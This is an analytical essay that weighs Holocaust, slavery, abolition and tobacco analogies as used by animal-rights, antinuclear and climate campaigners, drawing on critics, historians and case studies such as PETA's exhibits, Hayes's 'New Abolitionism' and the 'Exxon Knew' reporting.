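Amsterdam Alternative's *The Camp and the Farm* objects that point-by-point lists comparing farming to the Holocaust reduce it to the workings of the camps. The lists omit the centuries of massacres and pogroms, the gradual loss of rights and the takeover of a state by people who hated Jews, none of which has a counterpart in farming. This is a fair criticism of Sztybel's list, in which only five of the 39 similarities concern beliefs. But every comparison leaves things out, and this does harm mainly when the audience thinks nothing is missing.

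Some critics go further and say that nothing compares with the Holocaust. A UC Davis presentation on comparing suffering quotes the historian Peter Novick's retort that this amounts to telling other peoples "your catastrophe, unlike ours, is ordinary". Loeffler (2022) grants that comparisons rouse people from apathy, but complains that they force us into "undignified arguments over scales and degrees of suffering". The claim that the Holocaust was beyond comparison is also an argument about degrees of suffering.

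### Instrumentalisation

Kalechofsky objected to applying Jewish history to other causes. Saeed, in *The ‘Other’ in the Context of Human Slavery and Genocide*, quotes her as saying that Jews should be "sensitive to the transference of Jewish history into other contexts", because much had been taken from them and was often later used against them. She did not think that animals suffer less than people. She wrote that there was no proof that burning human flesh is hotter than burning animal flesh, and that the two kinds of suffering are separated by history, since people have left a record of theirs. She also contrasted Holocaust museums, which are places of sorrow and remembrance, with PETA's exhibit, which was for protest and reform.

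Davis, in her *Book Review* of Kalechofsky, answers that museums and protesters both want to end the crimes they show. The museum's statement supports her point, since Friedberg hopes that teaching people about the Holocaust will help a divided country examine itself. Using the Holocaust for a purpose therefore can't be wrong in itself, and the objection to the comparison needs to be narrower.

The political scientist Claire Jean Kim offers a narrower version. Her 2011 article on Holocaust and slavery analogies in the animal liberation movement is titled "Moral Extensionism or Racist Exploitation?" Moral extensionism means extending to new beings the concern that people already have for others. In her 2015 book *Dangerous Crossings*, which Cantens quotes, Kim describes how this can become exploitation. A speaker who cares about one wrong, x, equates it with another, y, because the public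 already condemns y. The speaker has no interest in y for its own sake and is "treating it as a means to an end". Kim says that this happens in many cases, so her objection need not apply to every comparison. She wants campaigners to recognise that forms of domination are connected and to oppose them together. She fears that each group will instead promote its own suffering and dismiss the other's, which she calls "mutual disavowal".

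Her account suggests asking, as a rough test, whether the speaker would have anything to say about slavery if she weren't talking about pigs. A vegan Twitter account failed this test badly in 2015, when it posted a picture that showed a lynched Black man alongside a pig. Its caption read, "Then we had racism, now we have speciesism." The journalist Quinn Que points out the past tense in Free Black Thought's *When Vegans Appropriate Atrocity*. The caption presents racism as over, which allows it to treat a lynching as a metaphor.

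Davis accepts a standard close to Kim's. She thinks anyone who compares their cause to an atrocity must understand the atrocity in its own right and must not treat it as less important than their cause. If a speaker does both and people still take offence, she suspects their resentment is "more proprietary than just". Her standard seems reasonable for a book like hers, but it is hard to see how a slogan or a billboard could meet it.

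Critics disagree about whether the campaigners are sincere. Syl Ko, who writes about race and animals, noticed that the people keenest on crude analogies were often the most resistant to thinking about racism and animal exploitation together. She concluded that most animal activists don't really believe the two are linked. Cantens thinks they do believe it but are misled by their theory, which treats every injustice as the same failure to give equal weight to equal interests. On that theory, a campaigner who fights one injustice is fighting them all, so she can't see how she could be using anybody. When PETA used the slavery comparison in a 2005 exhibit called "Are Animals the New Slaves?", its representatives said they were comparing oppressions, not equating African Americans with animals, but some Black Americans, including a local NAACP leader, still felt used.

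### Dehumanisation

First Things' *There PETA Goes Again* (2005) accused PETA's slavery exhibit of dehumanisation. It argued that people rightly called the Ku Klux Klan racist for equating African Americans with animals, and that the exhibit carried "the same odious message, just from the other way around".

Defenders reply that the purpose of the comparison matters, and that PETA wants to raise the status of animals, whereas the Klan wanted to lower that of Black people. Spiegel argued that only someone with a low opinion of animals will take offence. PETA's president, Ingrid Newkirk, made the same argument in 2005, when she apologised for the pain the Holocaust exhibit had caused but not for the comparison. Matt Prescott, who created the exhibit, argued that when survivors say they were treated like animals, it follows that animals are treated as they were.

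Survivors who say the victims were treated like animals are usually protesting, as Leon Kahn did, that the victims were people and not animals. The likeness does run both ways, but Prescott leaves out this protest when he reverses the comparison.

Cantens gives the critics' most careful answer. He agrees that arbitrary discrimination against animals is wrong and thinks the defenders' reply is correct as far as it goes, but he says they have mistaken the objection for a claim about rank. Drawing on the literary scholar Samantha Pergadia, he argues that a pair of images can work in either direction. PETA means to raise the cow to the level of human tragedy, but a viewer can instead lower the prisoner to the level of something expendable. For centuries Europeans justified conquest and slavery by classing other peoples as animals. People who still live with the results know this downward reading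 well, and they may see it in the panel whatever they think of cows. To them "animal" is an old insult as well as a biological category. This answers Spiegel because it explains how someone with a high opinion of animals could still find the exhibit degrading. Experiments can test how many viewers take it that way.

He also argues that animals can't be dehumanised, because nobody can make a pig feel less than human. James Baldwin wrote that as a small boy he despised himself, and therefore his parents and brothers, without knowing that the people who had penned them in intended this. Cantens says Singer's principle of equal consideration misses wrongs that consist in refusing a person recognition, such as giving a newborn a number instead of a name or denying the dead a funeral. If he is right, Sztybel's point about numbers replacing names is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory mouse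 loses nothing by being given a number.

This argument shows that the crimes against people contained something that farming does not, so the two can't be simply equivalent, but it doesn't show that pointing out that both involved cattle cars insults anyone. Cantens wants campaigners to keep connecting human and animal injustice, but through their shared history. He cites the historian Karl Jacoby's argument that domesticating animals provided a model for slavery, along with tools such as whips, chains and branding irons. In ancient Sumer, the word for a castrated slave boy, *amar-kud*, was also the word for a young castrated donkey, horse or ox. A hostile listener could also use these facts to degrade people. They are safer than PETA's panels mainly because explaining how slavers came to treat people as livestock also explains what was wrong with it.

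### Who is speaking

Many who make the comparison belong to the group whose history it uses. Alex Hershaft, who lived through the Nazi occupation of Warsaw, founded the Farm Animal Rights Movement and connects its work with his own past. Prescott is Jewish and lost relatives to the Nazis. In *Compassion and Commensurability* (2019), a vegan child of survivors describes losing 27 family members, whom the Nazis had taken to Auschwitz in cattle trains. The writer, too, used to say "as if they were cattle" without noticing that this implied such treatment was all right for cattle. The comparison with slaughter at first shocked and hurt the writer, who found it more acceptable only after reflection.

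Amsterdam Alternative acknowledges that survivors made the comparison first but denies that this justifies a campaign. Free Black Thought similarly distinguishes a survivor who chooses how to describe their own trauma from an activist who uses someone else's. In *Animals, Feminism, and Antiblackness*, Kim recalls being stunned when another woman said her descent from enslaved people gave her a "visceral" connection to animals. Kim, who is not Black, realised that her own sympathy for farmed animals could never have come that way.

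The speaker's identity matters most for instrumentalisation, because that charge is about using other people's suffering. The charge largely doesn't apply to Hershaft when he talks about his own life. It applies more to Prescott, because he used photographs of strangers who presumably never agreed to appear beside livestock. Identity is no defence against the charge of trivialisation, because the claim about 12 million deaths every four hours is the same whoever publishes it. It also does little against the charge of dehumanisation, because a passer-by who sees a prisoner next to a cow doesn't know who paired them.

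Belonging to the group also can't settle whether the comparison is right, since Kalechofsky and Prescott, who were both Jewish and both cared about animals, disagreed about it. A rule that only the victims' own group may speak would also favour people over animals from the start. Davis observes that humans, unlike hens, can protest when someone misappropriates their identity. This helps explain why campaigners won't treat offence as decisive, though it doesn't entitle them to ignore the protests.

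### True, and better left unsaid

Some people who accept the comparison still avoid making it. In *Animals' Rights, Veganism and Holocaust Comparisons* (2021), a Jewish vegan who once shared memes about the "animal holocaust" says that she still considers the comparison valid but now rarely uses it. In her experience, the people who responded well were already open to the cause, while some of those she outraged might have listened if she had chosen other words. This is one activist's impression, but she also has a moral reason that doesn't depend on it. Many survivors' families find any casual reference to the Holocaust disrespectful, and she sees nothing to lose by avoiding that hurt if she can describe what happens to animals in another way. Many other advocates feel the same way, according to Faunalytics' *Can We Defend The Holocaust Comparison In Advocacy*.

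She is happy to draw the parallel in a long conversation with plenty of context and objects only to the slogan, so she isn't concealing a belief, though Sztybel would say she is. She also advises campaigners to compare the systems and the oppressors' mindsets, but not the victims' experiences. This is shrewd advice for avoiding dehumanisation, because campaigners no longer compare prisoners to cows. But it makes the comparison between farmers and Nazis more explicit, so farmers may be more offended even if survivors' families are less so.

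### Weapons and coal

Hochschartner (2015), in *Animals, James Baldwin, and the 'Appropriation' of Others' Suffering*, suspects that most people on the left don't mind comparisons between different human sufferings, and object only when animals are involved. But most of the analogies that Friedberg condemns compare humans with other humans, so opponents of nuclear weapons and coal could face the same objection. Manfred Gerstenfeld, in *Holocaust Trivialization*, lists environmental problems and tobacco alongside the slaughter of animals, and says that campaigners on all these issues use the Holocaust "as an instrument for their purposes". His reason, given in The Jerusalem Post's *Trivializing the unbearable*, is that none of these things resembles a programme to demonise the Jews, exclude them from society and destroy them.

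The charge of dehumanisation mostly does not apply to campaigns against dangerous technology. Hunthausen compared a submarine to a camp where people had been burned, and those the submarine could burn were also people. Hansen is a partial exception, because his comparison put species in the place of the Jews whom the Nazis had loaded into boxcars.

It is hard to accuse opponents of nuclear weapons of trivializing the Holocaust, since they warn of the deaths of millions of people. The phrase "nuclear holocaust" may not even borrow from Jewish history. Davis, relying on research by Jon Petrie, reports that nuclear war was the most common meaning of "holocaust" in the early 1960s. The Nation, an American magazine, ran the cover line "Shelters When the Holocaust Comes" in November 1961. Petrie thinks that American Jewish writers adopted the word in that decade partly because it already evoked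 the dread of nuclear war.

"Auschwitz" is different, because anyone who uses the name borrows from the history of the Holocaust. Hunthausen used it to make a point about the cooperation of ordinary people around Puget Sound, which is close to the lesson that Friedberg wants people to learn from the Holocaust. But his four-word phrase doesn't make that point on its own, so people who repeat it without his explanation are more open to her criticism than he was. Hansen has less of a defence, because his reference to crematoria added horror to a forecast of extinctions, and he brought up the Holocaust only to argue against coal.

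Nuclear abolitionists borrow from the people who fought slavery, many of whom had been slaves themselves. Descendants of those people may reasonably ask what the antinuclear movement has done about racism. But campaigners can borrow from the antislavery movement without showing anyone's suffering beside a missile on a poster.

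## The view that the abolition of slavery is the model to follow

Many campaigners against dangerous technology would rather cite the success of abolition as a model than compare the harm they oppose to slavery. In May 1787 twelve men met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to end the British slave trade. Slavery was at least as old as written law, and British ships then carried more enslaved Africans than those of any other country. Parliament banned the trade 20 years later, and by August 1838 the enslaved people of the British West Indies were free.

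A practice can end as slavery did only if the causes that ended slavery, or others that would have the same effect, exist today. Showing that the practice is as wicked as slavery does not establish this, because it might rest on such different interests that the abolitionists' methods would not work against it.

### Nuclear weapons

The American writer Jonathan Schell helped link the word "abolition" to nuclear weapons with his book *The Abolition* (1984). Readers of his previous book, on the consequences of nuclear war, had complained that it offered no way out, according to the historian interviewed in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*. Schell proposed that the nuclear powers destroy their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks, so that a government that cheated would soon face a rearmed opponent and gain little.

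A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Schell's plan amounted to "agree to agree", since it relied on each nation knowing that nobody would benefit if the agreement broke down. Peace campaigners made the opposite complaint. McFarlane (1984), in a review also titled *The Abolition*, found the plan too close to what military planners would accept anyway.

Schell tried again after the cold war, when some 35,000 warheads remained. In *The Gift of Time*, Schell (1998) wrote of "the new abolitionists", many of whom had once planned nuclear war professionally. His introduction never mentions slavery. He takes his models from the campaign that had just won a treaty against landmines and from the convention that wrote the American constitution. But the change he describes in attitudes to nuclear weapons resembles an earlier change in attitudes to slavery, which Senator John C. Calhoun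 had called "a positive good" in 1837. People first accepted the weapons as a "horrifying expedient" and then, because they believed abolition was impossible, came to see them as "even a positive good".

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons later took up the language of abolition. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 for its work towards a United Nations treaty banning the weapons. That July, 122 countries voted for the treaty, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had taken part in the talks. By contrast, Britain was the leading slave-trading nation when it banned its own slave trade in 1807.

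When Britain debated abolishing the slave trade, an MP objected that other nations would simply take it over. A former army officer replied that a highway robber could excuse himself in the same way, by pointing to another robber down the road, according to *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), a study for the Sentience Institute, which researches how movements widen moral concern. This was a good answer about the slave trade, since Britain risked only money by stopping first, but it is less convincing about warheads, because a country that gives them up alone may fear an attack.

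### Mouhot and the energy slaves

The historian Jean-François Mouhot argues that burning fossil fuel is like owning slaves and that campaigners can learn from how slavery ended. His paper *Past connections and present similarities in slave ownership and fossil fuel usage* (2010) starts from the fact that machines now do the washing, carrying and digging that slaves once did for the rich. A litre of petrol contains about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a person does about 3 kilowatt-hours of work in a 40-hour week, so on his figures a litre equals three weeks of labour. Because an engine loses most of that energy as heat, a fairer figure is about one week, which still makes petrol very cheap compared with human labour.

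He adds that the fuel harms people through drought, flood and hunger, and concludes that this suffering and that of slaves are "now morally comparable". He admits that a slaveholder could see the person he hurt, whereas a driver can't, and that nobody burns oil to dominate or humiliate anyone. Intent counts against his comparison, as it did against Hansen's, because owning a slave always meant dominating someone. Kloor criticised the comparison in *A Tortured Analogy*. Rönnbäck (2013), in *Slave ownership and fossil fuel usage*, sympathised with Mouhot's wish to speed the move to sustainable energy but thought some of his arguments needed refinement.

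Mouhot thinks steam power helped end slavery, even though engines rarely replaced slaves directly and British cotton mills made slavery in the American South more profitable. In his account, steam let people imagine a world in which machines did the worst work, and it powered the presses that printed abolitionist pamphlets by the million. He infers that people condemn a practice more readily once they can picture living without it, and that rich countries should make clean energy their first priority. The advice is sensible, but the history behind it is rather speculative, because Mouhot searched the debates of the time and found that abolitionists hardly ever mentioned machines as an alternative to slaves.

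Mouhot also warns campaigners against self-righteousness. He cites the historian David Brion Davis, who suggested that the extreme rhetoric of William Lloyd Garrison, the American editor who demanded immediate emancipation, may have put off many potential converts. This warning fits poorly with Mouhot's own claim that his readers behave like slaveholders, though he tries to soften that accusation by blaming human nature in general.

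### Hayes's ten trillion dollars

In "The New Abolitionism," a 2014 article in *The Nation*, the American journalist Chris Hayes writes that there is "absolutely no conceivable moral comparison" between enslaving people and burning carbon. He instead compares how much money abolitionists asked slaveholders to give up with how much climate campaigners ask owners of fossil fuels to give up.

In 1860 slaves made up about 16 per cent of household wealth in the United States. Hayes calculates that the same share of American wealth in his own day would be about $10 trillion. Adjusting the slaves' sale prices for inflation would give $75 billion, but that would hide how much of the economy was at stake. The historian Eric Foner told him that slaves were worth more than all the country's banks, factories and railroads combined.

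Hayes borrows a calculation about fossil fuels from the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. To keep warming below 2°C, the world could release about 565 more gigatons of carbon dioxide by mid-century, but burning the reserves that companies and governments had already found would release 2,795 gigatons. Owners would therefore have to leave about 80 per cent of their fuel in the ground. Hayes cites a financial analyst's estimate that this would cost them roughly $20 trillion, then halves it to $10 trillion in case it is too high. He writes that powerful Americans last gave up that much wealth in 1865, after a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

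The two sums match exactly only because Hayes chose to halve one of them. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the result "neatly convenient". But his argument depends only on the sums being roughly similar, and it would be stronger with the full $20 trillion.

More seriously, the sums measure different things. Americans owned all of the slaves, who made up nearly half the wealth of the South. The fuel belongs to companies and governments around the world, so the loss would fall on a much larger economy. The price of a slave reflected what a buyer expected to earn after paying for food and guards. The fuel estimate seems to be a market value that leaves out the cost of extraction, and if so it exaggerates what the owners would lose. But emancipation gave the freed people their own labour, so much of the slaveholders' wealth was transferred to them. Nobody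 gains the use of oil that stays underground, which makes leaving it there costlier for society than Hayes's comparison implies.

Hayes also uses this history to predict how opponents will behave. Between 1805 and 1860 the average price of a slave rose from about $300 to $750 and the number of slaves from 1 million to 4 million, so their total value grew tenfold. Over the same period Southern politicians stopped apologising for slavery as a necessary evil and began to praise it. Hayes sees a similar change among Republicans during the American oil and gas boom. In 1989 Newt Gingrich co-sponsored a bill to prevent global warming, and in 2011 he called his appearance in a climate advertisement the "dumbest single thing" he had done in years. Hayes concludes that campaigners will probably need disruption as well as persuasion.

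Hayes is hopeful mainly because oil companies must keep raising money to drill, whereas slaveholders needed little new capital. The industry was spending $1.8 billion a day on exploration alone, so campaigners can attack it by persuading investors to leave and by blocking pipelines. His argument implies that the climate movement's best tactic was not available to the abolitionists.

According to History News Network, the writer Naomi Klein recommended the essay in her book *This Changes Everything*. She too saw abolition as proof that a movement can defeat entrenched wealth. Conservatives largely dismissed Hayes's disclaimers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation said the essay's central idea contradicted them, and The American Spectator's *Unlikely Bedfellows* mocked his "audacity" in comparing frackers with slave owners.

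### Animal abolitionists

Animal advocates have the best claim to descend from the abolitionists. William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the antislavery cause in Parliament, helped found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824. Li traces much of the early animal protection movement to the evangelical religion that also drove the antislavery movement.

Today the name "abolitionist" belongs mainly to followers of the American legal scholar Gary Francione, who thinks the basic wrong is that the law treats animals as property. He opposes campaigns for welfare reforms such as larger cages because they leave animals as property and may make customers feel better about buying meat. He asks advocates to promote veganism by peaceful persuasion instead. *Abolition Then and Now* (Wrenn, 2014) likens this to Garrison's approach and compares the tactics of the two movements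 one by one. Wrenn is a sociologist who largely shares Francione's view, but many of her findings count against it.

Garrison also relied on moral persuasion, and by the late 1850s many American abolitionists had given up on it. British campaigners had some success with a boycott that cut sales of slave-grown sugar by more than a third. American abolitionists tried to boycott everything that slaves produced, but abandoned the effort as futile. Francione asks for more than either boycott did, because a vegan must change most meals, while a British sugar buyer could switch to sugar from India. Wrenn says that laws brought about more change than any other tactic. Yet animal abolitionists depend on persuasion and boycotts, and Francione rejects legislative campaigns until public opinion has changed.

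Wrenn replies that some Black Americans were already free and counted as legal persons, so a legislature could extend that status to others. No animal has that status, and she thinks laws passed now could only regulate how people use their property. She also points out that animals have no Frederick Douglass, the escaped slave whose lectures and autobiography moved audiences across the North. The closest equivalent is Emily, a cow that escaped from a slaughterhouse and now has a statue in Massachusetts.

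Francione's opponents also cite the abolitionists as their model. After watching Steven Spielberg's film *Lincoln*, Matt Ball of Vegan Outreach, a group that supports gradual reform, praised the congressman Thaddeus Stevens for choosing "incremental advance over impotent anger". Wrenn, in *Appropriating Anti-Slavery Abolitionism in Anti-Speciesism Claimsmaking*, replies that Stevens never asked anyone to reform slavery or to own fewer slaves. She notes that all kinds of animal groups use antislavery history to justify decisions that she suspects they made for other reasons.

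Causes outside the animal movement also invoke abolition. Some opponents of abortion call themselves abolitionists, while some defenders of abortion rights argue that forced pregnancy is a kind of involuntary servitude, which the amendment that ended American slavery forbids. A coal company could cite Mouhot to argue that coal helped to free the slaves. Because so many rival causes can claim to follow the abolitionists, the claim is very little evidence that a cause is right or will win.

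### What ended slavery

British campaigners attacked the slave trade first because they thought Parliament would never free the slaves outright, but even this narrower effort failed for almost two decades. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen suggested a bill that would stop Britons from supplying slaves to France and its allies. Its backers presented it as a war measure, and Wilberforce kept silent in the debate. The bill passed the Commons by 35 votes to 13. Historians disagree about whether the act cut the British slave trade by a quarter or by three quarters, but it revived the campaign, and Parliament passed a full ban on the trade in 1807.

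The campaigners expected slavery to die out once the supply of new slaves stopped, but it didn't. In 1823 Parliament asked the colonies to restrict whipping and let slaves marry and own property. The colonies mostly ignored the request, and moderate politicians lost patience. According to Anthis and Anthis, several other pressures then combined.

Slave revolts added to the pressure on Britain to abolish slavery. The slaves of Saint-Domingue had defeated France and founded Haiti in 1804. Risings followed in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica at the end of 1831. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher, had planned something closer to a strike for wages in Jamaica, but the rebels burned more than 200 plantations before troops defeated them. A senior official at the Colonial Office then warned that the army could not hold the islands if the slaves rose together, and the naval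 commander in the West Indies expected another revolt unless Parliament freed the slaves.

Anthis and Anthis nevertheless conclude that the failed risings probably had little positive effect as political acts. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the warnings they report. Animal Charity Evaluators, in its study of the British movement, thinks the Demerara rising eventually made British opinion more favourable to emancipation.

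Religious groups also pressed for abolition. Quakers had opposed slavery since the seventeenth century, and by the 1830s Methodists and Baptists filled halls to hear missionaries whose chapels Jamaican planters had burned. The British public seems to have cared more about these white missionaries than about the slaves. In 1832 the churches helped campaigners ask every parliamentary candidate to pledge support for abolition, and about 200 did. A reform of the voting system that year also halved the number of MPs with West Indian interests.

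Parliament then paid the owners about £20 million, roughly 40 per cent of the national budget. The slaves received nothing and had to keep working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices", for 45 hours a week, until 1838.

Historians still argue about how much the campaign mattered. If slavery was already becoming unprofitable, later movements can learn little from the campaign except to be patient. Seymour Drescher thinks slavery mattered more to the British economy around 1800 than at any time before or after, which suggests that Britain gave up something valuable. Robert Fogel calculated that British consumers paid 48 per cent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four of slavery. But Fogel also thinks the 1833 act would have passed without the new voters, because aristocrats wanted to calm the public and protect things they cared about more. The campaign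 probably did help to defeat a profitable industry, though partly because the ruling class was more willing to give up slavery than its own power.

Neither persuasion nor money was enough to end slavery in the United States. David Brion Davis describes American abolitionism as always the cause of a small minority. Abraham Lincoln won the Republican nomination partly because he seemed more moderate than his rivals. When he offered in 1862 to pay slaveholders in the loyal border states for freeing their slaves, their representatives turned him down. Southern slaveholders ran their own states and fought a war to keep their slaves, whereas British planters were governed by a Parliament they no longer controlled and by 1833 were mostly arguing over how much compensation they would receive.

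### Different victims, different opponents

This contrast helps in judging which movements can follow the British path. Livestock farmers are in something like the British planters' position, since a parliament could outvote them and buy them out. But most voters eat meat and would have to give it up, whereas sugar could still be produced without slavery. Fossil fuels are easier to replace, because a lamp works equally well on wind power, but many of the largest reserves, like all nuclear weapons, belong to governments that no foreign parliament can overrule.

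The victims differ too. Enslaved people made slavery expensive and dangerous by rebelling, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote books that shaped British opinion. Hens can't rebel or write books, and neither can people who will live in a hotter world a century from now. Opponents of nuclear weapons have an advantage that the abolitionists lacked, because the voters they need to persuade would be among the victims of a nuclear war.

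Anthis and Anthis think animal campaigners can still learn from the British campaign against slavery. They recommend political campaigns over appeals to consumers, and a large but partial law, like the ban on the slave trade, before full abolition. They also advise treating people in the industry as unlucky investors. Buxton took this approach to slaveholders in 1823, when he called them more "unfortunate than culpable".

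On their reading, small reforms usually build momentum if the industry fails to carry them out fully. The reforms of 1823 helped the cause because the planters defied them. If farmers obeyed a law on larger cages, the public might well relax, as Francione fears, so the finding does not clearly refute him.

Hayes used the same history to argue for disruption, whereas Anthis and Anthis doubt that dramatic protests work before the public supports the goal. One success can't settle this dispute, because the campaigners may have won in spite of some of their methods. The American temperance movement also had churches, petitions and moral fervour, and many abolitionists belonged to it. It won a constitutional ban on alcohol in 1919, but the ban was repealed in 1933. A campaigner who studied only the abolitionists would probably overrate the methods that the two movements shared.

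### An unfinished abolition

Some Black activists object that people who borrow this history treat it as theirs to use. In 2011 PETA sued the marine park company SeaWorld under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished American slavery. To use the amendment, PETA had to ask a court to agree that SeaWorld's captive orcas were slaves. Elaine Brown, a former leader of the Black Panther Party, called the suit "beyond insulting" and a "cruel and racist joke".

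People with a family connection to slavery disagree about such comparisons. Montout (2020), in *L'esclavage des Hommes et des autres animaux*, writes as someone from a French Caribbean community where slavery is still painful for many, and she considers the comparison with animals necessary.

Another objection is that abolition was a less complete success than its admirers claim. W. E. B. Du Bois spent much of his career fighting the segregation that followed emancipation, and Angela Davis argues that American prisons still deprive Black people of power and personhood. In Britain, the abolitionist Elizabeth Heyrick wanted the slaves to be compensated before any planter, but Parliament compensated the planters instead. Anyone who presents the 1833 abolition as a model should at least explain who paid for it and who received the money. For a long time, people also described abolition as a gift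 from kind and pious Englishmen and gave little attention to rebels like Samuel Sharpe.

Wrenn takes this as a warning to animal advocates that ending ownership will not be enough if people still think of animals as things. Opponents of nuclear weapons face a similar problem, because governments would still know how to build the bombs after dismantling the last one. In 1984, Schell proposed using that knowledge as a deterrent against cheating.

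## The view that tobacco is the better comparison

Many climate campaigners prefer to compare oil companies to Philip Morris rather than to slaveholders, and some critics of AI companies also use the tobacco comparison. They need to show only that a company hid what it knew, which a jury can judge from internal memos without deciding how much a species or a future generation matters. The comparison also doesn't draw on any people's history of persecution, so charges of trivialisation and dehumanisation hardly arise.

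The drawback of the tobacco comparison is that it covers only deception. If Exxon had announced in 1980 that its fuel would heat the planet and kept selling it, campaigners couldn't have used the comparison against the company, although much of the warming might have happened anyway. Opponents of nuclear weapons have little use for it because a government that wants to deter an enemy advertises what its warheads can do. Animal advocates can use it against a producer who calls his sheds "chicken heaven", but proving that he misled shoppers doesn't show that chickens matter morally.

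### What the cigarette makers' documents showed

For about four decades, American tobacco companies lost no cases. They told juries that smokers had chosen the risk and that nobody could trace a particular death to cigarettes. The science had not changed much when they began to lose. Shulman (2012) reports in *Establishing Accountability for Climate Change Damages* that lawyers and historians who had fought the industry told a group of climate campaigners that the losses were due in large part to the companies' own documents.

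Those papers showed that the heads of the companies had agreed on a disinformation strategy as early as 1953, more than ten years before the US Surgeon General warned that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product". Outsiders saw little of this until a smoker's lawsuit in New Jersey brought out some of the documents in the 1980s. A paralegal leaked more in the early 1990s. In 1994 Minnesota sued Philip Morris and other companies. The state's attorney general aimed from the start to obtain and publish internal documents, and many of his colleagues mocked him for it. The companies hid papers under different corporate names and passed scientific reports through their lawyers so they could claim legal privilege. Philip Morris was spending $1.2 million a week on its defence, but the state's lawyers still obtained some 35 million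 pages.

Roberta Walburn, one of those lawyers, said the documents let her team tell jurors that they didn't have to believe the lawyers or their experts and could "just look at the companies' own words". Newspapers, which had long reported that smoking causes cancer, now reported that the companies had lied about it, aimed their marketing at children and adjusted nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. A federal court later found that Philip Morris and other companies had broken the racketeering law, which was written for organised crime, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009.

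It is less clear how much the documents reduced smoking. In government surveys, about 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25 per cent in 1997, the year before the Minnesota case came to trial. Most of the fall therefore came before most of the documents became public, and health warnings, taxes and bans on smoking indoors probably did more to cause it. The documents mainly changed who paid and whom the public blamed. The historian Robert Proctor, who often testifies against the industry, reminded the climate campaigners in 2012 that "Tobacco is not over", when more than 45 million Americans still smoked.

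### From cigarettes to carbon

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that the campaign against climate science had grown out of the campaign for cigarettes, and that some of the same people had worked on both. The physicist Frederick Seitz helped the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research before he became a prominent sceptic about global warming. Another physicist, Fred Singer, disputed the evidence on both second-hand smoke and climate. Oreskes and Conway thought these men cared less about money than about resisting regulation, which they associated with socialism. Their book shows that opponents of climate policy could draw on a tested method and on people who knew how to use it, though it doesn't show what any particular oil company knew.

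In June 2012 Oreskes and others brought about two dozen lawyers, scientists and experts on public opinion to La Jolla, California, to ask what climate campaigners could learn from the fight against tobacco. The hosts were the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Climate Accountability Institute, which planned to build on the research in *Merchants of Doubt*. The organisers did not yet have the industry documents they wanted, and wrote only that these "may well exist" in the industry's vaults. The lawyers listed ways to get them, including congressional hearings, libel suits and a subpoena from a sympathetic state attorney general. Stanton Glantz, who ran the main archive of tobacco documents, said the tobacco cases had started with one small box and the climate campaigners were probably in a better position.

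The group disagreed about how adversarial to be. One participant called outrage "hugely important to generate". Daniel Yankelovich, a veteran pollster, warned that "the more adversarial the discourse, the more minds are going to be closed", although he accepted that a lawsuit about disinformation might help, as it had with tobacco. Several others doubted that leaked documents would change many minds, because people tend to fit new facts to the views they already hold. Brenda Ekwurzel, a climate scientist, gave the example of one of the most influential pamphlets against the slave trade, a dry collection of facts from people who had taken part in the trade, with none of the moralizing of earlier pamphlets. Her example suggests that readers will make the accusation themselves if the evidence is good enough.

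Some opponents of tobacco also used language associated with the Holocaust and slavery. Proctor had just published a history of the cigarette called *Golden Holocaust*, with the words "the case for abolition" in its subtitle.

### "Exxon Knew"

The documents turned up three years later, in 2015, when reporters at InsideClimate News, and then a team from Columbia University's journalism school working with the Los Angeles Times, described what Exxon's scientists had told its managers. In 1977 one of the scientists, James Black, told senior executives that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. Campaigners summed up the reporting in the slogan "Exxon Knew".

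Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes tested the slogan in 2017 by reading 187 ExxonMobil documents written between 1977 and 2014. Of those that took a position, about 80 per cent of the internal papers and 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed articles acknowledged that warming was real and caused by humans. Only 12 per cent of the company's paid opinion pieces in the New York Times did so, and 81 per cent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that Mobil had published many of the early pieces before it merged with Exxon in 1999. Supran and Oreskes replied that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public before the merger, and that ExxonMobil had done so after it. In 2023 they and the physicist Stefan Rahmstorf found that between 63 and 83 per cent of the company scientists' projections had proved accurate.

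This is good evidence for a tobacco comparison as campaigners usually mean it. But Exxon published much of its climate research in scientific journals, whereas the cigarette makers worked hard to hide theirs. So it is fairer to accuse Exxon of telling newspaper readers something different from what it told scientists than to accuse it of keeping a secret. The wider industry recorded its intentions more plainly. In 1998 a group working under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising "uncertainties" in climate science.

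### Where oil differs from cigarettes

At La Jolla, Glantz himself pointed out the biggest difference, which is that tobacco companies offer no useful product but "we do need some form of energy". A smoker who quits gains years of life, while a town that gives up fuel before it has a replacement loses its heating and transport. Campaigners against tobacco could therefore treat the companies simply as opponents, and when health officials tried to work with them on a safer cigarette, the companies used the meetings to gather intelligence. Glantz thought climate campaigners would probably have to work with the energy industry at some point.

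Oil's usefulness does not excuse deception about it, but it means that someone can accept everything campaigners say about Exxon's conduct and still doubt that the remedies used against tobacco will work on oil.

The benefits of fuel also make its dangers harder to convey. The psychologist Paul Slovic told the workshop that people who gain from an activity tend to think its risks are low, and that the risks of climate change seem distant in time and place. Smokers feared lung cancer, and Oreskes asked what the "cancer" of climate change was. The best answer offered was that it depended on the region, with rising seas on the coasts and extreme heat in the Midwest. Proctor described a calculation that had been effective against tobacco companies. Cigarettes caused about one death for every million smoked and earned about a cent each, so a company made about $10,000 for every person it killed.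 He suggested a similar calculation for oil companies, but that would require an agreed number of deaths for each degree of warming and a fair way to divide them among producers.

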